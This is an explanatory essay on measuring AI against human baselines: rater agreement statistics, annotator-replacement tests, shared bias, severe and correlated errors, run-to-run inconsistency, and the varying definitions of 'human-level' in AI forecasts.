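Observed disagreement is the average difference between the scores that raters gave the same item. Expected disagreement is the average difference between any two scores in the whole set, whichever items they belong to. Alpha is 1 if raters always agree and about 0 if two scores for the same item are no more alike than two scores picked at random. It is negative if raters disagree more than they would by chance. In the example, alpha is 0.34 for a pair of people and −0.05 for the program paired with any person.

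For numerical scores, researchers usually square the differences so that large ones count more. Here two raters score two batches of four essays from 1 to 5:

| Batch | First rater | Second rater | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and strong essays | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 2, 2, 5, 5 | 0.91 |
| Strong essays only | 4, 5, 5, 4 | 5, 5, 4, 4 | 0.13 |

In both batches the raters differ by one point on two essays and agree on the other two, so the observed disagreement is 0.5. The expected disagreement is 5.57 in the first batch and only 0.57 in the second, where all the scores are close together. A low alpha can therefore mean that the raters were careless or that the items were too similar for anyone to tell apart reliably.

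Many researchers treat 0.667 as the lowest alpha that supports even tentative conclusions.

### What higher agreement can mean

Suppose two teachers' essay grades each correlate 0.7 with the essays' true quality, where 1 would be a perfect match. If the teachers err independently, their grades correlate only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 with each other. A model that makes no errors would correlate 0.7 with either teacher. It would agree with the teachers much better than they agree with each other, because only the teacher's grades would contain errors when the two are compared.

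Agreement is a sound test as long as everyone's errors are independent. A model whose scores correlate 0.6 with true quality would correlate 0.42 with each teacher and fail, while a model at 0.8 would correlate 0.56 and pass.

The test breaks down when raters share a bias. Imagine that both teachers unconsciously reward length, which in these essays has nothing to do with quality. Their grades correlate 0.6 with quality and 0.6 with length, and the rest is independent error. The teachers now correlate 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 with each other. Three models grade the same essays:

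| What the model measures | Correlation with each teacher | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Length only | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Both equally | 0.85 | 0.71 |

The perfect grader fails the test, with the same score as a program that counts words. Only the model that has copied the teachers' bias passes. Adding more teachers with the same bias would not help.

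Researchers cannot distinguish a less noisy judge from a biased one using agreement figures alone. If they suspect a particular bias, they can test for it, for example by adding long, bad essays and short, good ones. Otherwise they need a standard that does not depend on the same raters, such as expert judgments or later results.

### The alternative annotator test

Many studies report a measure of agreement and leave readers to decide whether it is high enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposed a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer. The procedure needs at least three human annotators (people who label or score items) and 50 to 100 items that they and the model have all judged.

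1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, work out how closely the model matches the remaining annotators, and how closely the person left out matches them.
2. Count the share of items on which the model did at least as well as that person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance from the person's share, because human work costs more. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than what is left.
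4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for the number of tests. If the model beats at least half of the annotators, it may replace them.

Suppose three people and a model decide whether an essay should pass. Ann says no, while Ben, Carla and the model say yes. If Ann is left out and compared with the other two people, she matches neither, while the model matches both, so the model does better on this essay. If Ben is left out instead, he and the model each match Carla but not Ann, so they tie.

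The allowance can decide the result. Suppose that on 100 essays the model does better than Ann on 20, Ann does better on 15, and they tie on 65. The model's share is 85% and Ann's is 80%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model does not beat her with no allowance, but it does with an allowance of ten percentage points (p ≈ 0.007). With an allowance of 20 points, it would beat her even if the two shares were swapped. A pass therefore means the model is not worse by more than the allowance, as in the non-inferiority tests for translation.

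Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten collections with six models and four ways of prompting. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with at least one kind of prompt. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, so current ones would probably do better. But trying many combinations of model and prompt makes it more likely that one will pass by chance, so researchers who do this should retest the winning combination on new items.

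The basic version can give a misleading result when a label is rare. The program that never flags a comment would pass it with a ten-point allowance, because the others did not flag most of the comments that any one person flagged. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels, and other versions for comparing a model with a single expert or for respecting minority opinions.

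In large projects, different people usually label different items, which rules out the original procedure. *AltRA-Test* (2026) solves this by repeatedly drawing a random set of items with several human labels each and replacing one of those labels with the model's. The model passes if the mixed labels agree with each other about as well as the all-human labels do. About 100 items are often enough. In simulations where the better annotator was known, the test was correct more often than existing methods.

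Neither test accounts for shared bias. Both treat the human annotators' shared judgments as the truth, so a model that scores longer text higher would pass easily if the annotators do the same.

### Models that agree with people more than people do

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI assistants leave people in control, for instance by helping students work out an answer without giving it away. OpenAI's o3 model scored the replies. It started each at ten points and deducted a fixed number for each fault, such as seven for telling the student the final answer. To check o3's scores, the researchers had 468 crowd workers score 900 of the replies, about five workers per reply.

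The alpha between o3 and the workers' mean score was 0.583, while the alpha between each worker and the mean of the other workers averaged only 0.320. This supports using o3 instead of one crowd worker, but one crowd worker is a low standard here. If these alphas behaved like ordinary correlations, two individual workers would correlate at only about 0.2, and a judge that captured the workers' shared view without noise would correlate at about 0.75 with their mean, well above o3's 0.583.

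Sturgeon and colleagues do not treat the workers' scores as correct. In the disagreements they examined between o3 and the workers, the researchers tended to side with o3, and they suspected that the workers lacked time or knowledge of the subject. But the researchers were not neutral, since they had written the rubric and chosen o3 to apply it. Teachers would be better judges of the replies to students, and the researchers recommend recruiting such experts.

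Four AI judges agreed with each other more than o3 agreed with people, with alphas between pairs of models from 0.718 to 0.797. The newer models agreed with each other more, which the researchers took as an encouraging sign of quality. It may be, but models with similar training could also share biases. The choice of AI judge made little difference to the assistants' ranking.

**Errors in translations.** *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026), by three researchers at Apple, is the most extensive recent comparison. Two professional annotators marked the errors in each passage of translated web pages, across 70 language pairs. A formula turned the errors into a score, with five points for a major error, one for a minor error and 0.1 for punctuation. The researchers then replaced each person in turn with a model and compared the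 resulting alpha with the alpha between the two people. They did the same with data from WMT's 2025 competition, where the annotators marked errors but chose the score themselves.

The table shows how often the difference was statistically significant for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest of the four models overall. The WMT row counts each combination of language pair and type of text separately.

| Translations | Comparisons | Gemini agreed with people more | People agreed with each other more | No significant difference |
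|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, from English | 19 | 4 | 2 | 13 |
| Web pages, into English | 19 | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| Web pages, between other languages | 32 | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| WMT 2025 | 44 | 8 | 20 | 16 |

Gemini exceeded human agreement most often on translations between languages other than English, mainly because people agreed unusually little on them. Nearly every alpha in the study was below 0.667, and the few exceptions that the researchers name measure agreement between people, not between a model and people. Almaghout and colleagues warn against concluding that models can replace human annotators where the annotators are so unreliable. They also doubt that 0.667 is a realistic threshold for such detailed work.

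People and models both had more trouble with minor translation errors than with major ones. As translation systems improve, minor errors account for more of the difference between systems, so developers have to rely more on the judgments that are least reliable.

Gemini's scores helped to reveal a problem with the human scores for translations from English into Hindi and Thai. The alpha between the two rounds of human annotation was negative or close to zero, and Gemini agreed much better with one round than with the other, which suggests that something went wrong in the round it agreed with less. A model can be useful for finding suspect annotations even if nobody trusts it to replace the annotators.

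The models shared a bias when they scored translations into Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead, and the instructions required both people and models to score these zero. The people did, and their alpha was above 0.90 for every type of text, though a mixture of zeros and ordinary scores also raises alpha, as in the first batch of essays. The models gave these translations high scores because the translations were otherwise accurate, and their alphas with the people were negative. Because the models agreed with each other, a researcher who checked one AI judge only against another would have missed the bias.

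### Choosing between research proposals

Experts can also disagree so much that researchers have to discard most of the experts' verdicts to get an answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested how well models predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, got 60% of the 92 pairs right, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. The other models all scored within the range expected from guessing, with the lowest at about 41%.

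Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 original proposals. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, with four scoring each proposal. At first, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

The answer key therefore uses only verdicts in which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Discussion and strong confidence together raised agreement to 68%, and the larger gap in scores raised it to 77%. That figure measures agreement on the clearest cases, and researchers would agree much less often on an ordinary pair of proposals.

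Baig and colleagues simulated the 77% rather than having researchers take the test. They used scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person behind the answer key, drew one score for each proposal, and checked whether the preferred proposal had the higher score. They left out ties, which probably raised the human figure. But the two scores often came from different people, who may use the scale differently, so Baig and colleagues think their estimate is slightly too low.

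The samples are also small. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 68–86% for the human figure and 50–70% for Fable 5. These intervals understate the uncertainty, because the pairs reuse 50 proposals and some proposals appear in ten pairs. People were probably better than Fable 5 at this task, but it is unclear by how much.

The schedule allowed the researchers about six minutes to assess each proposal and four to discuss it. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that this is too little time to form a considered opinion, and that Fable 5 also used few tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and could not search the web. More reasoning did help Fable 5, which scored 48% on its lowest reasoning setting and 60% on its highest. Another reader asked whether models would benefit from debating each other, since only the humans could talk.

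Some of the models' failures were plain errors of judgment. For example, swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Other failures are harder to classify. Each proposal answered a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. The rubric said not to focus on how well the proposal answered its question. The models did so anyway, which violated the rubric, though someone who had asked the question might well have wanted it answered. Hiding the question improved the models' scores by 17 points on 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

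Some models agreed more with people after seeing examples of earlier human preferences, but others did not. The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. A model can therefore agree more with people by learning their habits, without getting better at judging research.

The researchers also disagreed for different reasons. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions and traced 17% of the disagreements to one person misreading the proposal, and 9% to someone not knowing about earlier work. A better judge would avoid these errors. But 23% arose from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would work in new situations, and 21% arose because the researchers weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. In those cases both researchers may have judged competently, and a model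 that agrees with one of them has not made a mistake.

Tests that measure results instead of agreement can give a very different impression. Jaffe and Sherburn scored designs for machine-learning experiments by how well they worked, and Claude Opus 5.5's designs beat the human experts' best attempts. Designing an experiment with a measurable goal is a different skill from choosing between safety proposals, so both findings may be right. But these ten researchers' preferences may also be a poor guide to which research would succeed. Carrying out some of the proposals would test this better than collecting more opinions about them.

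### Errors in the answer key

Human answers can be wrong even in fields where a correct answer exists. Suppose physicists write an answer key for 50 calculations, and a model disagrees with it on five. Those five answers count as the model's mistakes even if the key is wrong.

An uncorrected answer key limits a good solver's score. If all five mistakes are in the key, a solver who makes none scores 90%. A model can score higher only by making some of the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key, so near the top of the scale, a higher score may mean worse work.

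When a model and a person disagree about a physics calculation, physicists can redo it to find out who was right. Disagreements about an essay or a research proposal usually can't be checked this way, and they count against the model. Even in physics, rechecking only the answers marked wrong can raise the model's score but never lower it, because wrong answers that match a wrong key go unnoticed. A fair audit would also recheck a random sample of the answers marked right.

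## Why matching the average does not show reliability

Suppose raters score summaries from 1 to 5, where 1 means unusable. A human writer gets a 4 for 80% of summaries and a 5 for the other 20%. A machine gets a 5 for 80% and a 1 for 20%. Both average 4.2:

human: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.2

machine: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2

If the scores are independent, the machine wins 64% of pairwise comparisons, ties 16% and loses 20%. A study could accurately report that the machine matched or beat the human in 80% of comparisons, even though a fifth of the machine's summaries are unusable and none of the human's are.

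Which of the two a customer should choose depends on what an unusable summary costs. Say the human charges $30 per summary and the machine $1. The machine's expected cost is then:

$1 + 0.2 × cost of an unusable summary

For a club newsletter, where an unusable summary might cost $10, the machine's expected cost is $3 per summary, and it is the better choice. For contracts, where an unusable summary might cost $1,000, the machine's expected cost rises to $201, and the human is the better choice. The human becomes the better choice once an unusable summary costs more than $145, a threshold that can't be calculated from the average score or the win rate.

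Engineers in fields such as aviation therefore set separate limits for the worst failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies this practice to AI agents, systems that take actions such as issuing refunds. It leaves severe failures out of its overall reliability score and reports them separately, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average. Similarly, GPT-5's win rate on GDPval did not show that raters had called about 3% of its losing work catastrophic.

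Real ratings show the same problem in a milder form. In 2024, *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* compared notes by physicians and by a language model for handing emergency patients over to other doctors. The reported averages for completeness were close, at 4.16 out of 5 for the physicians and 4.00 for the model. But 12 of the 150 ratings of the model's notes were a 2, compared with 3 of the 150 for the physicians. (The published counts actually average 4.21 and 3.89, so the reported averages also make the gap look smaller than it was.)

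Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, studied the reports that tell a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital. Clinicians at a Dutch hospital scored 292 pairs of summaries, one written by a doctor and one by GPT-4o, without knowing which was which. The median total score was 14 out of 15 for both. Two reviewers also decided whether they would trust each summary in routine care. For 14.7% of the AI summaries and 4.5% of the doctors', at least one reviewer would not. The AI summaries were less complete but more concise, and because the total added these scores together, conciseness could make up for missing information.

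The study also left out six cases in which the AI tool failed to produce a summary. In routine use, a doctor would have had to write those summaries. But the selection also helped the doctors. Only 300 of the 1,065 patients discharged that week had a finished letter, and the study did not count late or missing letters against the people who should have written them.

### Errors that every copy makes

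Many offices have a second person check important work. If two people each miss 5% of errors, independently of each other, both will miss only 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05), or 25 out of 10,000. If a company instead uses two copies of one model, and both miss the same 5%, the second copy catches nothing that the first missed. Then 500 of the 10,000 errors get through, even though each copy is as accurate as each person.

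Shared errors also harm the same group of people every time. If 100 doctors each know all but one of 100 equally common dangerous drug combinations, each missing a different one, a patient with any of these combinations has a 1% chance of seeing the doctor who will miss it, and a second opinion would catch the mistake. A model that misses one combination also has a 1% error rate, but it fails every patient with that combination in every hospital that uses it.

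Using a different model for the second check may help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but accurate models had similar errors even across companies.

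Some of this agreement is less worrying than it seems. Exam questions often include a tempting wrong option, which misleads people too. Where the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are counted as making the same mistake. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure the share of one model's errors that another would miss.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tests this more directly. If 15 models each got 80% of questions right and erred independently, their majority vote would be right 99.6% of the time. The actual majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, perhaps sometimes by a lucky guess, but a user would not have known which model to believe.

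Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors might affect job applicants. In their simulation, 20 firms offer the same job, and each interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If all the firms used the same model, 75% of applicants would get no interviews. If each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% would get none. If the firms' choices were independent, only 0.3% would get none (0.75²⁰), but good recruiters also tend to agree on who is qualified, so this isn't a fair target. The concern is that qualified people whom most models underrate would struggle to find a firm that rates them differently.

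The same problem affects AI raters. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

### Different results from the same request

A model that gets 80% of tasks right in a single round of testing might succeed every time on those tasks and never on the rest. An employer could then learn which tasks to give it. Or it might have an 80% chance of success on every task. It would then succeed five times in a row on only 33% of them (0.8⁵), and nobody could predict which run would fail. Testing the model once on each task cannot distinguish the two cases.

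Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks, such as searching the web and working with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Where possible, they set the models' temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero, but agents that could solve a task still often failed it on another run. Over two years of new models, overall reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on the general-assistant tasks, while accuracy improved much more.

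Part of this result may come from how they measured consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs on a task, its consistency for that task is:

(2p − 1)²

Five successes out of five give a consistency score of 1, but so do five failures out of five. An agent that goes from always failing a task to succeeding four times out of five has become much more useful, yet its consistency falls from 1 to 0.36. This may be one reason why small models were often as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another, that large models can approach a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

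For most users, a better measure is the share of tasks on which a system succeeds every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind test, uses a measure of this kind. It has 544 elementary questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four similar ones, and a model passes a group only if it answers all four correctly on every repeat. The top five models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try, but on average they passed only 85.8% of the groups. According to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with just over 92%.

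Much of the drop is simple arithmetic. If errors are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right 88.5% of the time, and a person who is right 99% of the time would do so 96% of the time. Human scores on this test would need to follow the same rule.

A chatbot can also answer the same question differently on different days, so asking it once does not show whether it is reliable. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately and reliably, but they were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer to a question it had previously answered well.

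### Errors that readers miss

An error that a reader notices costs a few minutes, while one that goes unnoticed can end up in a decision. In the example with the $30 writer, suppose the customer pays someone $10 to check each machine summary and has the human rewrite any that the checker rejects. An unusable summary that gets through costs $500. If the checker catches 90% of the unusable ones, the expected cost per summary is:

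$1 + $10 + 0.18 × $30 + 0.02 × $500 = $26.40

That is cheaper than hiring the human for everything. If the checker catches only half, the cost rises to $64, more than twice the human's price, even though the machine's summaries are the same.

Some errors are almost impossible to catch without the source. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models for conclusions broader than those in the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped the limits on who or what it applied to, described a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action. For example, one trial found that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The model LLaMA 3.3 called the drug an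 effective and safe treatment for such patients, and a doctor who read only the summary would find nothing odd about that.

For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had human summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which experts summarize research for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the human ones (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If 30% of the human summaries had contained a broad conclusion, for example, about 68% of the AI summaries would have.

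Telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies often made things worse. The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion, compared with 20 of the abstracts themselves:

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

When Peters and Chin-Yee repeated the test on some of the models, the overall results hardly changed, so a reader would not have noticed the problem from a second run. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero did help, reducing the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

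Under the study's strict standard, a summary counted as too broad if it said that coffee "does not" cause extra heartbeats where the abstract said it "did not". Nobody checked whether the broader claims were justified or how much harm they could do. Peters and Chin-Yee add that experts writing for other experts may be more careful than, say, university press officers. The models tested date from March 2025 or earlier. The study is still unusually informative because it counts the same kind of error for people and machines on the same articles, but it can't show whose mistakes were more dangerous.

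Readers can also miss findings that AI has made up entirely. In April 2026, the researcher Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarize a paper Illingworth had written, and the summary included a false finding that poetry improves memory by 27%. The paper was about poetry workshops on environmental change, not memory. Illingworth (2026) explains in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* that the error was obvious only to someone who had written the paper. Most people would not have checked the paper. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links in its answers, according to Reeves (2026) in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*.

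A model could make checking easier by flagging its own doubtful work. When Rabanser and colleagues asked agents how confident they were after each task, newer agents gave figures closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one matches its success rate perfectly without helping a checker find the failures. To help, its confidence must be lower on the tasks it failed. Newer agents were generally better at this on the airline tasks but not on the general tasks.

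### Questions unlike those in the test

The error rate depended heavily on the question in one of the largest international tests of AI answers about the news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions in 14 languages, and 271 journalists rated the 2,709 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sources were missing or did not support the claims in 31% of the answers, and 20% had a serious accuracy problem.

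Excluding problems with sources, 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 48% of those about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. If these two questions represent simple facts and fast-moving news, someone who asks nine simple questions for every one about fast-moving news would get an answer with a significant problem 13% of the time. For someone who asks them in the opposite proportion, the figure would be 44%, so a single average would not describe either person's experience.

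The test also differed from ordinary use in ways that could have raised or lowered the error rate. The prompts asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's reports where possible, which few users request. Some broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test. The organizers had to choose the questions early, so the test probably included fewer breaking stories, on which assistants tend to struggle.

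Many models also succeeded less often when Rabanser and colleagues rephrased the instructions without changing the meaning. Most of these models coped well with simulated technical faults, which one might have expected to be harder.

Real users also argue with a model's answers. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) reports on a study backed by UNESCO and University College London, in which all 15 models abandoned accurate answers about the climate after users pushed back. A test that asked each question once would have recorded only the accurate answers. Answers that were accurate when tested can also go out of date. Full Fact found chatbots presenting old figures and policies as current, and rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

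### Comparing failures on both sides

The news test has no human baseline, because nobody gave the same questions to people and had journalists rate their answers in the same way. Its results therefore can't show that AI assistants are less reliable than a reporter, a well-informed friend or an hour of searching. The EBU acknowledges that all news organizations sometimes make such errors, and points out that they have procedures for correcting them. The raters also worked for organizations that compete with AI assistants for readers, and they knew that the answers came from AI, though not which assistant had written each one. The test is still good evidence that people should not have relied on these assistants for news without checking.

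A smaller test did compare chatbots with an alternative. The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots were better at avoiding the falsehoods, although the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). For someone who would otherwise have used a search engine, a chatbot with a fairly high error rate could still have been the more reliable choice on such questions.

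People are often unreliable in the same ways as machines. They get tired and skim, and whole professions can learn the same false belief from the same textbook. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study in which 28 graders with a shared rubric hardly agreed, and were inconsistent even when regrading the same work. In a British medical exam, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. The expert peer reviewers in King and Worthington's study made incorrect claims almost three times as often as Claude did. In the example with two equal averages, the person could just as well be the one whose work is unusable a fifth of the time.

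A machine's shared errors can be easier to fix than those of 100 doctors, because a developer who finds one may be able to correct it in every copy at once. So a machine can be more reliable than the average person, or than most experts, but showing this requires figures other than average quality.

One measure of reliability is how often the AI and the humans make severe errors on the same items, using a definition of "severe" that the researchers chose beforehand. Measuring this takes a lot of data. If a study finds no severe errors in 100 summaries, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 summaries without a severe error. To have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 1% from a rate of 2%, researchers need roughly 2,300 summaries each from the AI and the humans. Most of the studies that found AI performing as well as humans were far smaller.

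Researchers could also measure how the machine's results vary when it repeats the same items, including reworded versions. They would need to do something similar for humans, such as having several people do each item or having the same person repeat it some weeks later. They could then report how often each side gets an item right every time, and how often two people, or two runs, fail on the same item.

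Reliability also depends on how many severe errors remain after normal checking. Suppose a machine makes severe errors in 2% of its summaries and a person in 4%. If readers catch only a quarter of the machine's errors, because the text is so fluent, but three quarters of the person's, then severe errors remain in 1.5% of the machine's summaries and 1% of the person's. The person's summaries are therefore safer after checking, even though more of them contained severe errors at first.

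Mehri and colleagues had clinicians judge AI-written and doctor-written summaries for the same patients, but the AI wrote each summary only once, and nobody could edit it. In the hospital's regular system, doctors must review and edit the AI's draft before it goes out. The important comparison for patients is between the serious errors left in those edited summaries and the serious errors in summaries that doctors write themselves.

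## How forecasts of AI progress define the human

A forecast of when AI will reach human level also needs a comparison group, but forecasters usually have to imagine that group from a sentence or two, which surveys have worded in different ways. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey from 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that match a "typical human", and one expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) explains that AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, adopted this definition and made it more demanding. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, and the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* each use their own wording.

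| Survey | Human | Tasks | Machines must do them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | A typical human | Most professions | At least as well |
| AI Impacts | Human workers | Every task | Better and more cheaply |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | The median human paid to do the task in 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Better |
| AI Futures Project | Humans | Every cognitive task | Better |

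All four use the abbreviation HLMI, for high-level or human-level machine intelligence, so readers can easily compare their forecast dates without noticing that the targets differ. Only the 2019 survey specifies which worker it uses for comparison and from what year. The year matters because people can improve with the help of machines, which raises the standard AI has to meet.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the AI Impacts survey of autumn 2023, which had 2,778 respondents. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 survey, the median forecast was 2030. That survey left out physical work, which probably explains some of the difference, but it also came later and had different respondents. AI Impacts did not say whether the "human workers" in its definition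 were average or outstanding ones, so its respondents may not all have had the same people in mind.

The forecast date for human-level AI can depend as much on the share of tasks machines must do better as on which humans they are compared with. Suppose machines overtake the median worker on 100 tasks at different times, and the dates follow a bell curve centred on 2030 with a standard deviation of four years. Machines would then be ahead on half the tasks by 2030, 90% by 2035, and all 100 only around 2040.

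Other details of wording can have even larger effects. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to carry out every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% date for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks, although a machine that can do every task should be able to carry out every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason. People asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have made them more cautious. Even with one definition, the 50% date for HLMI was 34 years away when people gave probabilities for fixed years and 17 years away when they gave years for fixed probabilities.

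Because these effects are so large, the surveys cannot show how much a forecast depends on which humans AI is compared with. A better test would randomly split one sample in half and give each half a different definition, with only the comparison group changed. *Forecasting AI Progress* used two definitions, its own and AI Impacts', but it gave them to different samples, and the definitions also differ on tasks and cost.

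### A different human for every milestone

AI Impacts also asked about 39 narrower tasks, and these name a wide range of people:

| Task | Standard |
|---|---|
| Translate most types of text in popular languages | Someone fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation |
| Translate a newly discovered language from one bilingual document | A team of human experts |
| Write a high-school history essay | High grades, and no alarm from plagiarism detectors |
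| Write a novel or short story | Good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list |
| Read a passage aloud | An expert listener can't tell it from a voice actor |
| Fold laundry | The median clothing store employee, including speed |

Current models almost certainly meet the milestone for ordinary translation, which requires only the level of an untrained bilingual person. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat professional agencies in most language pairs at WMT 2025. That result does not show whether models meet the milestone for translating a newly discovered language, which has a much stronger comparison group and allows almost no material to learn from. Chatbots can surely write the history essay too, since plagiarism detectors check for copied text, not AI writing.

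The best-seller milestone is harder to judge. AI stories did well against stories by successful novelists in Lawrence's test, but they were very short, and a book's sales also depend on its marketing and the author's name. Even if no AI novel reaches the list, people can still argue about whether one was "good enough" to.

Some milestones restrict how the machine learns. The Go milestone requires a machine to beat the best players after playing no more games than they have. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had already beaten the champion Lee Sedol when the survey asked about Go, but that victory doesn't count because it had played too many games. According to the question, AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, and Lee about 50,000 in his life.

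### Four tests and a college graduate

Forecasting websites need questions that somebody can eventually settle, so they tend to replace "human-level" with specific tests. Metaculus has done this since 2020 with *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). A single system has to pass four tests that are supposed to be easy for a typical college-educated person. One test requires a maths score at the 75th percentile of students taking the SAT, the American college admission exam. By this standard, a typical college-educated person is better at maths than three quarters of those students.

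By February 2026, Ethan Mollick counted three of the four tests as passed, with only an old Atari game remaining, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). But he credited the three passes to three different models, and the question requires a single system to pass all four tests. It also requires that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, which outsiders can hardly check for a model trained on much of the web. The question could therefore stay open long after models have the abilities it was meant to test.

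The forecasts may reflect this. In October 2025, the median date was October 2027. A year later, it was September 2027 on Metaculus, so it barely moved during a year of fast progress. The estimate for the companion question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), moved from October 2033 in October 2025 to April 2030 in early December 2026.

### Skilled adults and well-educated adults

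In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that compares AI with "skilled adults". As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarizes it, a general system is "Competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th and "Virtuoso" at the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. By this standard, the general systems of 2024 had not reached "Competent".

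Naming a percentile is clearer than naming a typical human, but somebody still has to decide who counts as skilled. A version of the scale in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists smart speakers such as Siri as "Competent" at a narrow range of tasks, but it is unclear which skilled adults do the same job. The general levels are also more demanding than they sound, because a system that matched the median lawyer, nurse and translator would be more versatile than almost any person. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also attributes to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel the criticism that the scale has no category between narrow and general.

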